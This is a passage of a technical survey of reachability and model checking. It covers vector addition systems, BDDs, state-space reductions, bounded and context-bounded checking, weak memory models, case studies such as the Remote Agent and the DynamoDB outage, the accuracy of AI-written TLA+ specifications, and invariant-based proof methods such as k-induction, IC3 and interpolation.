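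The problem is hard because a net can test a counter for zero indirectly. It cannot do so directly, because any step that is possible when a place is empty is also possible when the place holds tokens. If it could, two counters would be enough to simulate a Turing machine, and the problem would be undecidable. Czerwiński and Orlikowski test a counter c that never exceeds some limit M by keeping a partner counter equal to M − c. The net moves units from the partner to c and back again, and subtracts 1 from a third counter, b, for each unit moved. If c was 0, the net can move M units each way, which lowers b by 2M. If c was not 0, the partner held fewer than M units, so b falls by less. Counter b starts with exactly 2M for each test, and the target requires it to be exactly 0 at the end, so a run that treats a nonzero c as 0 in any test can never reach the target. An "at least" target cannot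 enforce this, because it also allows b to end above 0. The rest of the proof builds the starting values of b for larger and larger M, up to the size of the Ackermann function.

These bounds still stand. Chen, Fu and Fu (2026), in *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete*, treat the general problem as settled and study systems with a fixed number of counters. Without separate control states, exact reachability is PSPACE-complete for three, four or five counters, but the best known upper bound for six is a tower of exponentials. Reachability also remains decidable in some extensions of the model. Guttenberg, Keskin and Meyer (2025), in *PVASS Reachability is Decidable*, settled a long-standing question by proving this for systems with one stack as well as counters. *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026) proves it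 for systems whose runs branch like trees, and lists the problem for nets whose tokens carry unordered data as still open.

Because the exact problem takes so much computation to solve, researchers also study over-approximations of it. One is the continuous version, which allows fractional steps, such as half a step. *Reachability in Fixed-Dimensional Continuous VASS* (2026) reports that this version is NP-complete, meaning that a "yes" always has a short proof that is quick to check but may be hard to find. Deciding which outputs a ReLU neural network can produce is also NP-complete.

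### Clocks and other continuous variables

A hybrid automaton combines finite control with variables that change continuously. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a tank whose water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with a valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 with the valve in the other. If every continuous variable is a clock that runs at the same constant speed, reachability is PSPACE-complete. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the system can pause, makes it undecidable. The proof simulates a machine with two unbounded counters. A real-valued variable can store a counter's value n within a limited range, for instance as 1/2ⁿ.

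Henzinger and colleagues also give a decidable class in which variables can change at any rate within a given interval. A variable must get a new value whenever its interval of rates changes, and the system cannot compare variables that have different intervals. The first condition excludes the water tank, because moving the valve doesn't reset the water level.

### State explosion

Even when the question is decidable, there may be too many states to search. Each extra bit can double the number of states, so 10 bits give up to 1,024 and 300 bits give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe. This growth is called state explosion.

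The number of interleavings grows even faster. Two threads that each take 10 steps can interleave in 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. Many interleavings pass through the same states, so recording visited states saves a lot of work. If only the threads' positions matter, two threads have 11 × 11 = 121 states and three have 1,331. But ten threads have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, before we count any data.

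The simplest way to handle a very large state space is to check a smaller model. Stephan Merz's tutorial *Model Checking* does this for the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which two computers exchange encrypted random numbers to prove their identities. The model has two honest participants, Alice and Bob, who take part in one session each, and an intruder who can store only one message. In a fraction of a second, Spin finds a run in which Alice contacts the intruder, who then uses her number to impersonate her to Bob. This flaw had gone unnoticed for about 17 years after the protocol was published. Adding Bob's name to the second message prevents the attack, but the model cannot reveal errors that need several sessions at once.

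Other remedies keep the model and change how the search stores or explores its states. Binary decision diagrams, partial-order reduction and symmetry reduction preserve the verdict if the tool applies them correctly. Bitstate hashing can change the verdict because it can miss a reachable bad state.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram, or BDD, stores a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no tests instead of a list. Suppose three processes share a lock, and bits a, b and c show which are in the critical section. The bad states are those with at least two bits set: 110, 101, 011 and 111.

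We start with a full decision tree that tests a, then b, then c. It has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests, and each of its eight leaves shows whether that combination is bad. We then simplify the four tests of c at the bottom:

- After a = 0 and b = 0, the state is safe whatever c is, so we remove the test.
- After a = 1 and b = 1, the state is bad whatever c is, so we remove this test too.
- After 01 and after 10, the state is bad exactly if c = 1, so the two branches can share one test.

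Four tests remain: one of a, two of b and one of c. With n processes, the same simplification leaves 2n − 2 tests, because all that matters on the way down is whether zero, one or more than one bit has been set so far. For 100 processes, 198 tests describe a set of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bad states.

To search with BDDs, a tool also stores the step relation as a diagram, with one copy of the variables for the state before a step and another for the state after. It computes Post(X) by intersecting this relation with X, removing the old variables and renaming the new ones. To remove a variable, it takes the "or" of the cases where the variable is 0 and where it is 1. Each "and" or "or" takes time roughly proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. With a fixed order of variables, each set has exactly one simplified diagram, so the tool can tell immediately whether a round has added any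 states. This is still the forward search from the first section, and both of its verdicts remain exact.

The main risk is that the diagrams become too large. Merz's example is the final carry when adding two n-bit numbers. The diagram grows exponentially with n if it tests all the bits of the first number before any of the second, because it needs a separate branch for each possible first number. It grows linearly if it tests the bits in pairs, starting with the lowest, because it only has to track whether there is a carry so far. Finding the best order for the variables is NP-hard, so tools use rules of thumb, such as keeping related variables together. For multiplication, every order leads to exponential growth. Message queues also tend to produce large diagrams, which is a problem for protocols. Even with small diagrams, the search may need too many rounds. For example, an n-bit counter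 that goes up by one at each step takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps to reach its last value.

BDDs work best on hardware with a regular structure. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke, McMillan, Dill and Hwang, 1990) reported checking a pipelined circuit when tools that stored states one by one could handle perhaps a few million. Merz reports later successes with more than 10¹⁰⁰ states, but adds that a system with a few hundred bits has that many, and that realistic hardware and software are much larger. Users usually have to leave out detail through abstraction to check these larger systems.

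### Partial-order reduction

Partial-order reduction avoids exploring different orders of steps that do not affect each other. Suppose one thread sets its private variable x to 1 and another sets its private variable y to 1, with both variables starting at 0. If we write a state as the values of x and y, the full search visits 00, 10, 01 and 11. Both orders end in 11, so the reduced search can follow 00 → 10 → 11 and skip 01. For two threads with 10 private steps each, the reduced search explores one interleaving out of 184,756 and visits 21 states out of 121. For ten such threads, it visits 101 states out of 26 billion.

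This reduction is correct only if nothing depends on the skipped states. If the bad condition were "x = 0 and y = 1", the reduced search above would miss it. The tool must therefore treat any step that can affect the property as visible and explore such steps in every relevant order.

Merz describes two further traps. The first involves steps that are not possible yet. Suppose process 1 can take either step A or step C, process 2 has to take step B before C, and both must take C together. At the start, A and B are possible and independent of each other, but a search that explores only A first misses every run in which C follows B, because process 1 can no longer take C after A. The second trap is a loop. If a process can repeat a step that leaves the state unchanged, a search that explores only this step returns to a state it has already visited and stops without trying the other processes.

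Holzmann and Peled's method avoids both problems. It counts a step as safe if the step is invisible and independent of all steps of other processes, including steps that are not yet possible. If some process can take only safe steps in the current state, the search explores that process alone and delays the others, but it must return to them before completing a loop. The tool can identify safe steps from the program text before the search, so the method adds almost no work.

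The saving depends on how much the processes interact. In Peterson's algorithm, every step reads or writes a variable that the other process also uses, so the method finds no safe steps. In programs with pointers, the source code often does not show whether two pointers refer to the same memory, so a tool must assume that they might and loses part of the saving. Dynamic partial-order reduction avoids this by observing which memory the threads actually use.

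### Symmetry reduction

When several processes run the same code, many states differ only in which process is which. The faulty lock in the previous section has 13 reachable states. Swapping its two processes turns 100 into 010 and 201 into 021, for example. If we keep one state from each pair, 8 remain: 000, 100, 110, 201, 211, 221, 200 and 210. These include the violation, 221, and the search still finds it in four steps.

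The reduction grows with the number of processes. Ten processes with three positions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of positions. If only the number of processes at each position matters, 66 remain. Treating n processes as interchangeable can reduce the number of states by a factor of at most n!, which is about 3.6 million for ten processes.

The reduction is correct only if renaming the processes leaves the initial states, the steps and the property unchanged. The railway controller that gives the east train priority does not meet this condition, because the trains follow different rules. The earlier model of Peterson's algorithm does not meet it either, because it always starts with turn = 1, and swapping the processes would change this to turn = 2. Allowing both starting values restores the symmetry. A property about one particular process, such as "process 1 never enters", also breaks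 the symmetry.

Symmetry reduction requires extra computation because the search must recognise equivalent states. If the processes are fully interchangeable and do not store each other's numbers, sorting their local states is enough. With more complicated symmetries, the problem can be as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their nodes, and the extra computation can cancel out the benefit of the reduction.

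### Bitstate hashing

Gerard Holzmann, the creator of Spin, introduced bitstate hashing in the late 1980s for searches whose visited states do not fit in memory. The search keeps a long array of bits, all initially 0, instead of storing each visited state. A hash function maps each state to a position in the array. When the search reaches a state, it checks the bit at that position. If the bit is 0, the search sets it to 1 and explores the state. If the bit is 1, the search treats the state as already visited and backtracks.

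This saves a lot of memory. If each state takes 100 bytes, one gigabyte can store about 10 million states in full, but it has 8 billion bits. However, two different states can have the same position. The search then skips whichever comes second, along with any states reachable only through it. If the hash function spreads states evenly, then after 100 million states about 1 bit in 80 is set, so a new state has a 1 in 80 chance of being skipped. Using two hash functions, and skipping a state only if both bits are set, reduces this to about 1 in 1,600.

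The search still computes every state on its current path in full and follows only actual steps, so the states it visits under-approximate the reachable set. It can find real bugs but cannot prove safety. Repeating the search with different hash functions will usually skip different states, which improves the chance of finding a bug but still gives no proof. TLC takes a similar but much smaller risk by storing a 64-bit fingerprint of each state. A collision is possible but very unlikely unless the search visits billions of states.

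## Finding concurrency bugs in real code

Bitstate hashing skips states more or less at random, so the user cannot tell which runs it missed. Other bug-finding methods skip runs by a rule, such as ignoring every run with more than ten steps or more than two switches between threads. If they find nothing, the user at least knows which runs are free of the bug.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking turns the question of whether a bad state is reachable in exactly k steps into a logical formula. Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state, T(s, t) that s → t, and B(s) that s is bad. With ∧ for "and", the formula is

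I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ)

Any states s₀ to sₖ that make this formula true form a counterexample. The tool passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and repeats this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It keeps no list of visited states. When the solver finds that a few of the values contradict each other, it can rule out many runs at once.

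For the faulty lock, each state takes five bits, two for each process's position and one for the lock. With k = 3 there is no solution, because the only states reachable in exactly three steps are 000, 211 and 121. With k = 4 there are four solutions, one for each combination of which process tests the lock first and which sets it first.

Counting steps works less well for larger programs. *Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Programs* (2005) notes that error traces in software are usually long, so k has to be large and the formula may become too big for the solver. CBMC, a widely used checker for C, limits loop iterations instead. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, which is called unwinding. It then gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it, so that every assignment becomes an equation. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The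 C Bounded Model Checker*, use a function that computes the absolute value of x. It sets y to x, and then to −x if x is negative. In equations, this is

y₁ = x, y₂ = −x, y₃ = y₂ if x < 0, otherwise y₁

CBMC adds the claim that the error occurs, which here means that −x does not fit in 32 bits. The solver takes about four milliseconds to find x = −2,147,483,648, the lowest 32-bit integer, whose negation is too large by one. If the user leaves the overflow check off, CBMC reports success on the same function because it has nothing to check.

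Unwinding a loop twice leaves out every run that needs a third iteration. To detect such runs, an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body checks that the loop has finished. If the solver shows that this assertion cannot fail, no run goes past the bound, and "no bug found" is a proof for all runs. In Kroening and colleagues' example of a binary search through 16 numbers, the assertion holds with a bound of six and fails with any lower bound. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) notes that, for cryptographic code whose loops always run 256 times, the guarantee no longer depends on the bound once the unwinding assertions pass.

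Some loops have no useful limit. Another program in Kroening and colleagues' chapter repeatedly takes and releases a lock, and CBMC misses its bug with a bound of one but finds it with a bound of two. The program lowers its count of held locks even in an iteration that took none. The count cannot be negative, so it wraps round from 0 to its largest value, and in the next iteration the program releases a lock that it does not hold. If a loop can always continue, the method can find bugs but cannot prove safety. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0*, a 2024 guide to another verifier, the tool therefore returns "true" with this method only if it has fully unwound the program's loops and found no bug. If it finds no bug but has not fully unwound the loops, it returns "unknown".

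In practice, most bounds are small. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 checks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Each check uses a harness, a short piece of code that calls the function under test with unspecified inputs and specifies what should hold. About half the checks set an explicit loop bound, and the median of the largest bound in each was two. All the projects enabled unwinding assertions, and only two checks failed them, so the small bounds were nearly always enough for the inputs the harness allowed. But 63% of the harnesses restrict those inputs, and their results don't cover the inputs they exclude.

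### Limiting the number of switches

When a program has several threads, the solver or search also has to choose which thread runs next. A context switch is a point where one thread stops and another continues. In *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software*, Qadeer and Rehof (2005) proposed limiting the number of context switches while letting each thread take any number of steps between them. They proved that any such limit makes reachability decidable for recursive threads, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the program and exponentially with the number of switches.

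The bug in the faulty lock needs two switches between processes to appear. Process 1 tests the lock, process 2 tests it and sets it, and then process 1 sets it too. One switch is not enough because process 1 would never resume. It would stay either outside its critical section or inside it with the lock closed.

Two threads with 10 steps each have only 20 schedules with at most two switches. There are two schedules in which one thread finishes before the other begins. With two switches, one thread runs from start to finish at one of the nine points between the other's steps, which gives 9 × 2 = 18 more. The number rises quickly with the limit, but stays far below the total:

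| Switches allowed | Schedules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 182 |
| 4 | 830 |
| No limit | 184,756 |

With 100 steps each, there are 200 schedules with at most two switches and about 9 × 10⁵⁸ in all.

Musuvathi and Qadeer (2007), in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, refined the idea by limiting only preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. A switch is free if the running thread has finished or has to wait. This means that even a search with no preemptions can follow a program to its end. Suppose there are n threads, each with at most k steps, of which at most b can make it wait. The number of runs with exactly c preemptions is then at most

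C(nk, c) × (nb + c)!

The first factor counts the ways to choose c places for the preemptions among nk steps, and the second counts the orders in which the resulting stretches can run. The total grows exponentially with c, but only like kᶜ with the number of steps, which is usually by far the largest of these numbers. The search tries all runs with no preemptions, then all with one, and so on. If it finishes all runs with up to c preemptions without finding a bug, any remaining bug needs at least c + 1 preemptions.

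### How many switches real bugs need

This order of search is useful only if real bugs need few preemptions. Musuvathi and Qadeer tested it on 16 bugs in five programs. Seven were known bugs they had put into the code, and nine were new. Three of the 16 needed no preemptions, seven needed one, five needed two and one needed three. In one of the new bugs, the main thread deleted a message channel that a worker thread was still using. Triggering the bug took one preemption, just before the worker entered a critical section, and six free switches. A depth-first search had not found it after a couple of hours.

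This sample is small, and the search that found the nine new bugs tries runs with few preemptions first, so it would tend to miss any that need many. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by starting from bugs that developers had already reported. It examined 105 concurrency bugs in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Of these, 101 (96%) needed at most two threads to occur, although some of these programs run hundreds. For 92%, forcing a particular order on at most four memory accesses or lock operations was enough to trigger the bug every time. Lu and colleagues chose reports that clearly explained the cause, which may favour simpler bugs.

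The pattern holds less well for operating systems. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 200 bugs and found that one or two threads were enough for 98.5% of them. However, 27.5% also needed a hardware interrupt at a particular moment. A search that switches only between threads would miss these, even with no limit on switches, unless it also models interrupts. In addition, Syzbot, the main automated testing service for Linux, cannot trigger 45% of the bugs because they depend on hardware or settings that its virtual machines lack.

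### Turning threads into a sequential program

Many verifiers accept only sequential programs. Sequentialisation lets them search a concurrent program by first rewriting it as a sequential one. Lahiri, Qadeer and Rakamarić, in *Static and Precise Detection of Concurrency Errors in Systems Code*, build on a method by Lal and Reps in which the threads take turns for a fixed number of rounds. The difficulty is that what thread 1 does in its second turn depends on what thread 2 did in between. The sequential program gets around this by guessing. For two threads and two rounds, it works as follows:

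1. Make two copies of the shared variables, one for each round. The first copy gets the initial values, and the second gets guessed values. Keep a record of the guess.
2. Run all of thread 1. At some point it moves to round 2, and from then on it uses the second copy.
3. Run all of thread 2 in the same way, starting from the values that thread 1 left in each copy.
4. Compare the first copy with the guess. If they differ, discard the run.

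For the faulty lock, suppose the guess is that lock = 1 when round 2 begins. Process 1 reads 0 in the first copy, moves to round 2 and sets the second copy to 1. Process 2 also reads 0 in the first copy and sets that copy to 1. The first copy now matches the guess, so the run is possible in the original program, and both processes are in their critical sections. A guess of 0 would not match, and the program would discard that run.

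A bounded model checker can treat the guesses as further unknowns in the formula. Only one thread's call stack exists at a time, so the method also works for recursive threads.

### Running the real program

All these methods need a formula or a model, whereas stateless search runs the actual program while a tool controls the scheduling. *Software Model Checking* (2005) describes an early example, VeriSoft, which explores systems of processes written in languages such as C. Musuvathi and Qadeer's tool, CHESS, does the same for threads that share memory. CHESS does not store visited states, because a running program's state includes data inside the operating system that is hard to capture. To try another schedule, it restarts the program, repeats the earlier choices up to some point and then makes a different one. This covers the schedules for one test with fixed inputs, so it misses errors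 that occur only with other inputs.

Without a record of visited states, the search may reach the same state by thousands of different interleavings. Dynamic partial-order reduction, which Flanagan and Godefroid introduced in 2005, removes much of this repetition:

1. Run the program once, and record which memory each step reads or writes.
2. Look for two steps by different threads that use the same memory, where at least one of them writes and nothing in the program forces their order.
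3. Go back to just before the earlier step, and let the other thread go first.
4. Repeat until there are no untried orders left.

Suppose two threads each take nine private steps and then write to a shared variable x. The first run shows that the two writes to x are the only steps that conflict. A second run reverses their order, and these two runs cover all 184,756 interleavings.

CHESS reduces the work differently, by switching threads only when they use locks or other synchronization variables. In each run, it checks that these operations determine the order of all accesses to ordinary data. If they do not, the program has a data race, meaning two threads can access the same data at once and at least one of them writes to it.

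Combining these reductions with a limit on switches takes some care. The reduction may keep an interleaving that needs more switches than an equivalent one it drops, so the search can miss a bug that was within the limit. Musuvathi and Qadeer (2007) study this combination in *Partial-Order Reduction for Context-Bounded State Exploration*.

### When memory is not up to date

So far, every write has taken effect at once for all threads. Real processors relax this rule to save time. A processor typically puts a write into a store buffer, a short private queue, and continues with its next instruction before the value reaches memory. Suppose x and y are both 0, and two threads run the following code:

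- **Thread 1:** x := 1, then a := y
- **Thread 2:** y := 1, then b := x

In each of the six interleavings, a or b ends up as 1, because the last step is always a read that comes after both writes. With store buffers, both can be 0, because each thread can put its write into its own buffer and then read the other variable from memory, where it is still 0.

To model this in a transition system, we add the contents of the buffers to the state and add a step that moves the oldest write in a buffer to memory. Every old run is still possible, since a buffer can empty immediately, but new states become reachable. A checker that considers only interleavings therefore under-approximates the hardware's behavior, and its "safe" verdict may be wrong.

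Peterson's algorithm has this pattern because each process raises its flag and soon afterwards reads the other's. Process 1 writes flag₁ and turn into its buffer, reads flag₂ = 0 from memory and enters its critical section. Process 2 does the same and reads flag₁ = 0. After six steps, both are in their critical sections. The search of the 32-state model found this state unreachable, which was correct under that model's assumptions. A fence, an instruction that makes the processor empty its buffer before it continues, prevents this. Each process needs one between writing turn and reading the other's flag. On processors that can also make two writes visible in the opposite order, each process needs another fence between raising its flag and writing turn. Without it, the bug from swapping those two lines returns.

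### Three cases

In 1997 a group at NASA used Spin to check part of the Remote Agent, an AI-based program that was to control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model of how tasks lock the properties they depend on, such as whether a camera is on. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks. Each search took 20 seconds or less and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states. They found five errors, four of which came from unexpected interleavings.

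One of these errors was in a process that checks a counter for new events and, if it finds none, sleeps until one arrives. If an event arrives between the check and the sleep, the process misses the signal that should have woken it. The faulty lock has the same kind of gap between its test and its assignment. The group recommended the same kind of repair, preventing anything from happening between the two steps.

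The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999 and got stuck within a day. Two threads were waiting for each other. The cause was the same kind of gap between a check and a sleep, but in a different part of the program. That code was written after the group's first check, and more than 300 hours of system testing had not triggered the error. Over a weekend, members of the group who had not been told the cause picked out about 700 suspicious lines and modelled them in Java, and Spin found the deadlock. In the core of the trace, one task checks the counter, the other signals an event, and then the first goes to sleep. Some members had recognized the pattern from 1997, so the search mainly confirmed a suspicion.

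Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011, mostly to check designs before they become code. An early success was with DynamoDB, a database launched in January 2012. *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* recounts that the engineer who created its replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms had tested them extensively and written informal proofs before modelling them in TLA+. The model checker then found that a particular combination of failures, recoveries and normal operation could lose data. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that the shortest trace showing the bug has 35 high-level steps.

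DynamoDB was also at the centre of an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, which affected most of Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia, as InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports. The error was in the software that maintains DNS records, which tell other computers where to find a service. A Planner produces numbered plans for these records, and several Enactors apply the plans and delete old ones. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a Spin model from Amazon's public account, with one Planner and two Enactors. Spin stored 23,201 states and reported a violation. Its search went as deep as 285 steps, but the essential events are few:

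1. The slow Enactor takes plan 3 and checks that it is newer than the current plan.
2. The fast Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, but leaves plan 3 because it is not old enough.
3. The slow Enactor applies plan 3, relying on its earlier check.
4. The fast Enactor resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3, which is now the active plan, so the DNS records disappear.

Here too, a process acts on a check that is already out of date, and three switches between the Enactors are enough to trigger the bug. Making the check, the update and the clean-up one atomic step removes the violation from the model. Younas had no access to Amazon's internal design and already knew what had gone wrong. The model therefore shows that a search can find this kind of error, but not that Amazon's engineers would have thought to model it beforehand.

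### Models and harnesses written by AI

Modelling takes much longer than searching, but a language model used to speed it up can hide the bug. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (muratbuffalo, 2025) describes a second model of the outage, which began as ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one atomic step. This made the race impossible, so a checker would have declared the model safe. The race appeared after the blog's author split the step into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

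*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) measured how often such attempts succeed. It tested 25 open-weight models on descriptions of 26 systems, using four prompting methods with 650 attempts each. The method that did best on syntax produced syntactically valid TLA+ in 26.6% of attempts. Only one method produced any specifications that passed TLC, in 8.6% of its attempts. Some failures came from missing modules and directory conflicts rather than from the logic. The models included Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

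*TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI-written specifications with TLC, warns that even a passing result can be meaningless, because the property may be trivially true or the system may be unable to leave its initial state. It therefore also uses mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors to check whether the property catches them. Writing a specification is harder still when it has to match existing code. *SysMoBench* (2025) sets AI agents this task for real systems, the simplest of which is a spinlock, a lock that waiting processes keep testing in a loop. The agent has to decide which steps are atomic and what the lock should guarantee, and a mistake in either can hide a bug.

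People make such mistakes too. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 of their 2,005 harnesses, and 21 of those 35 still pass verification. In one, a programmer meant to compare a two-byte result with its expected value but left out a pair of brackets. Without them, C compares only the lower byte, and the check passes whenever the upper byte is not zero, even if the result is wrong. A language model helped find these errors by flagging suspicious specifications, which one of the researchers then reviewed.

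AI-written harnesses can help sort real bugs from false alarms if another tool makes the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests a system called Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. A language model writes a harness for each warning, Evident checks that the harness does not exclude the reported error, and a static analyser that over-approximates the program's behaviour decides whether the error is possible. With GPT-5.5, this removed 102 of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. When the language model made the decision itself, it removed more false alarms but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs.

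A language model can also supply the interleaving for a concurrency bug. *Mizzle* (2026) requires each of the language model's bug reports to include an interleaving and a proof that the program can follow it to the error. A proof assistant, which checks each step of the proof, then accepts or rejects the report. This prevents false alarms about the modelled program, but it does not catch bugs that the language model never reports.

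## Proving that a bad state cannot be reached

Bounded model checking cannot prove a program safe if one of its loops may run forever. To do this, a verifier usually needs an inductive invariant, a condition Inv on states that meets three requirements:

- **Start:** every initial state satisfies Inv.
- **Step:** if s satisfies Inv and s → t, then t satisfies Inv.
- **Safety:** no bad state satisfies Inv.

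With ⇒ for "implies" and ¬ for "not", these are

I(s) ⇒ Inv(s)
Inv(s) ∧ T(s, t) ⇒ Inv(t)
Inv(s) ⇒ ¬B(s)

Every run begins in a state that satisfies Inv, and every step preserves Inv, so all reachable states satisfy Inv and none of them is bad. Each requirement involves at most one step, so a solver can check it without following any run. For programs that use numbers, the solver is usually an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic.

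According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2026), a system has such an invariant exactly when it is safe. The smallest is the reachable set, and the largest is the set of all states from which no bad state is reachable. Peterson's algorithm has 32 possible states, of which the smallest invariant contains 20 and the largest 28. The four states outside the largest are 331 and 332, where both processes are in the critical section, and 231 and 322, which lead to them. A verifier can use whichever invariant is easiest to find.

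### Why a true property may not be inductive

A counter x starts at 0, and each step sets x := (x + 2) mod 8, so 6 leads back to 0. The bad state is x = 7. The counter is safe because x only takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6.

The obvious candidate for Inv is "x ≠ 7". It meets the start and safety requirements but fails the step requirement, because 5 satisfies it and leads to 7. The counter never reaches 5, but the step requirement covers every state that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley calls a state like 5 a counterexample to induction. It shows that the condition is too weak to be proved by induction on its own, not that the system is unsafe.

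The condition "x is even" meets all three requirements. No other condition does, because 1, 3 and 5 all lead to 7, so a proof has to rule out all the odd numbers.

Bradley gives an example with two integers, x and y, that both start at 1. Each step adds x to y and then adds 1 to x. The claim y ≥ 1 is true but not inductive, because a step from x = −1, y = 1 gives y = 0. The missing fact is x ≥ 0, which is inductive by itself. Once we have proved it, we can prove y ≥ 1 by induction. In a second version, each step sets both x and y to x + y. Here x ≥ 0 is not inductive by itself, because y might be negative, and neither is y ≥ 1, but the two together are. Methods that build an invariant one fact at a time have to deal with such mutual dependence.

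### k-induction

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a method that keeps the original property P and assumes more of the past. For a chosen number k, it makes two checks:

- **Base case:** P holds in the first k states of every run. This is bounded model checking.
- **Induction step:** whenever P holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

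With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. For the counter, the induction step fails until k = 4:

| k | Safe states in a row that lead to 7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 7 |
| 2 | 3 → 5 → 7 |
| 3 | 1 → 3 → 5 → 7 |
| 4 | None, because only 7 leads to 1 |

The base case for k = 4 also holds, since the first four states are 0, 2, 4 and 6. This proves that the counter is safe without any reference to even numbers. Peterson's algorithm needs only k = 2, because no state leads to 231 or 322.

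The method fails if the counter can also leave x unchanged in a step. The path 5 → 5 → 5 → 7 is then possible, with any number of 5s, so the induction step fails for every k. Sheeran and colleagues solve this by considering only paths that never repeat a state. The longest such path to 7 is again 1 → 3 → 5 → 7, so k = 4 works. With this restriction, the method is complete for finite systems, but the solver has to compare every pair of states on the path, and the necessary k can be very large. Most of the examples they had tried needed only a low k.

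Even this restriction may not help in an infinite system. If x is an integer that grows by 2 at each step without wrapping around, the path … → −1 → 1 → 3 → 5 → 7 never repeats a state and has no beginning. So no k is large enough, although "x is even" still proves the claim immediately.

### IC3

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, adds small facts to the property until it becomes inductive. Bradley introduced it in 2011 in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*. The algorithm keeps a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ is the set of initial states, and each later Fᵢ over-approximates the states reachable in at most i steps. For the counter, it can proceed as follows:

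1. F₀ contains only 0, and F₁ begins as "x ≠ 7".
2. The solver looks for a state in F₁ that leads to a bad state, and finds 5.
3. The only step from F₀ leads to 2, so the counter cannot reach 5 within one step. IC3 can therefore block 5, which means removing it from F₁.
4. Before doing so, IC3 tries to remove more states for the same reason. In binary, 5 is 101, so "x ≠ 5" means "the first bit is 0, or the middle bit is 1, or the last bit is 0". IC3 drops parts of this condition as long as the rest holds at the start and after a step from F₀. It can drop the first two parts, which leaves "the last bit is 0" and removes 1, 3, 5 and 7 together.
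5. No state in F₁ now leads to 7, so IC3 creates F₂ and checks whether "the last bit is 0" also holds there. It does, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. F₁ and F₂ are now equal, so no step leads out of F₁, and F₁ is an inductive invariant.

Step 4 is called generalisation, and its result depends on which parts IC3 drops. If it drops the last two, it keeps "the first bit is 0", or x < 4. This is true of 0 and 2 but not of 4, so it does not carry over to F₂. IC3 then finds 5 again in F₂ and traces it back to 3, which is still in F₁. In binary, 3 is 011. The only part of "x ≠ 3" that holds both at the start and one step later is "the last bit is 0", so the poor choice only delays the proof.

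*A-IC3* (2026) adapts the generalisation strategy as the search runs. The hardware checker rIC3 solved 653 problems with this method and 603 with its standard strategy.

If tracing states backward leads to an initial state, IC3 has found a counterexample. Bradley notes that IC3 is often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs but has found deep bugs that other formal methods could not find. Each query covers a single step, so IC3 needs relatively little memory. It also handles facts that depend on each other, because it can carry several of them together from one set to the next.

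### Interpolation

In *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, McMillan (2003) derives an over-approximation from a failed search for bugs. The method splits the bounded model checking formula into two parts. Part A contains the initial state and the first step, and part B contains the remaining steps and the bad state. The two parts share only s₁, the state after the first step.

If the solver proves that A and B contradict each other, the method can extract an interpolant from the proof, which is a condition on s₁ that follows from A and contradicts B. Every state one step from an initial state satisfies the interpolant, and no state that satisfies it can reach a bad state within the steps in B. The method adds the states that satisfy the interpolant to the initial ones and repeats until it finds no new states.

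Suppose B allows at most one further step to x = 7. The interpolant must then include 2 and exclude 5 and 7, so "x < 4" is a possible choice. This choice fails in the next round because it includes 3, which leads to the bad state by the path 3 → 5 → 7. The method cannot determine whether 3 is actually reachable, so it starts again with a longer B. If B allows three further steps, the interpolant must exclude 1, 3, 5 and 7. Only even numbers remain, so the method will find the proof whichever interpolant the solver produces.

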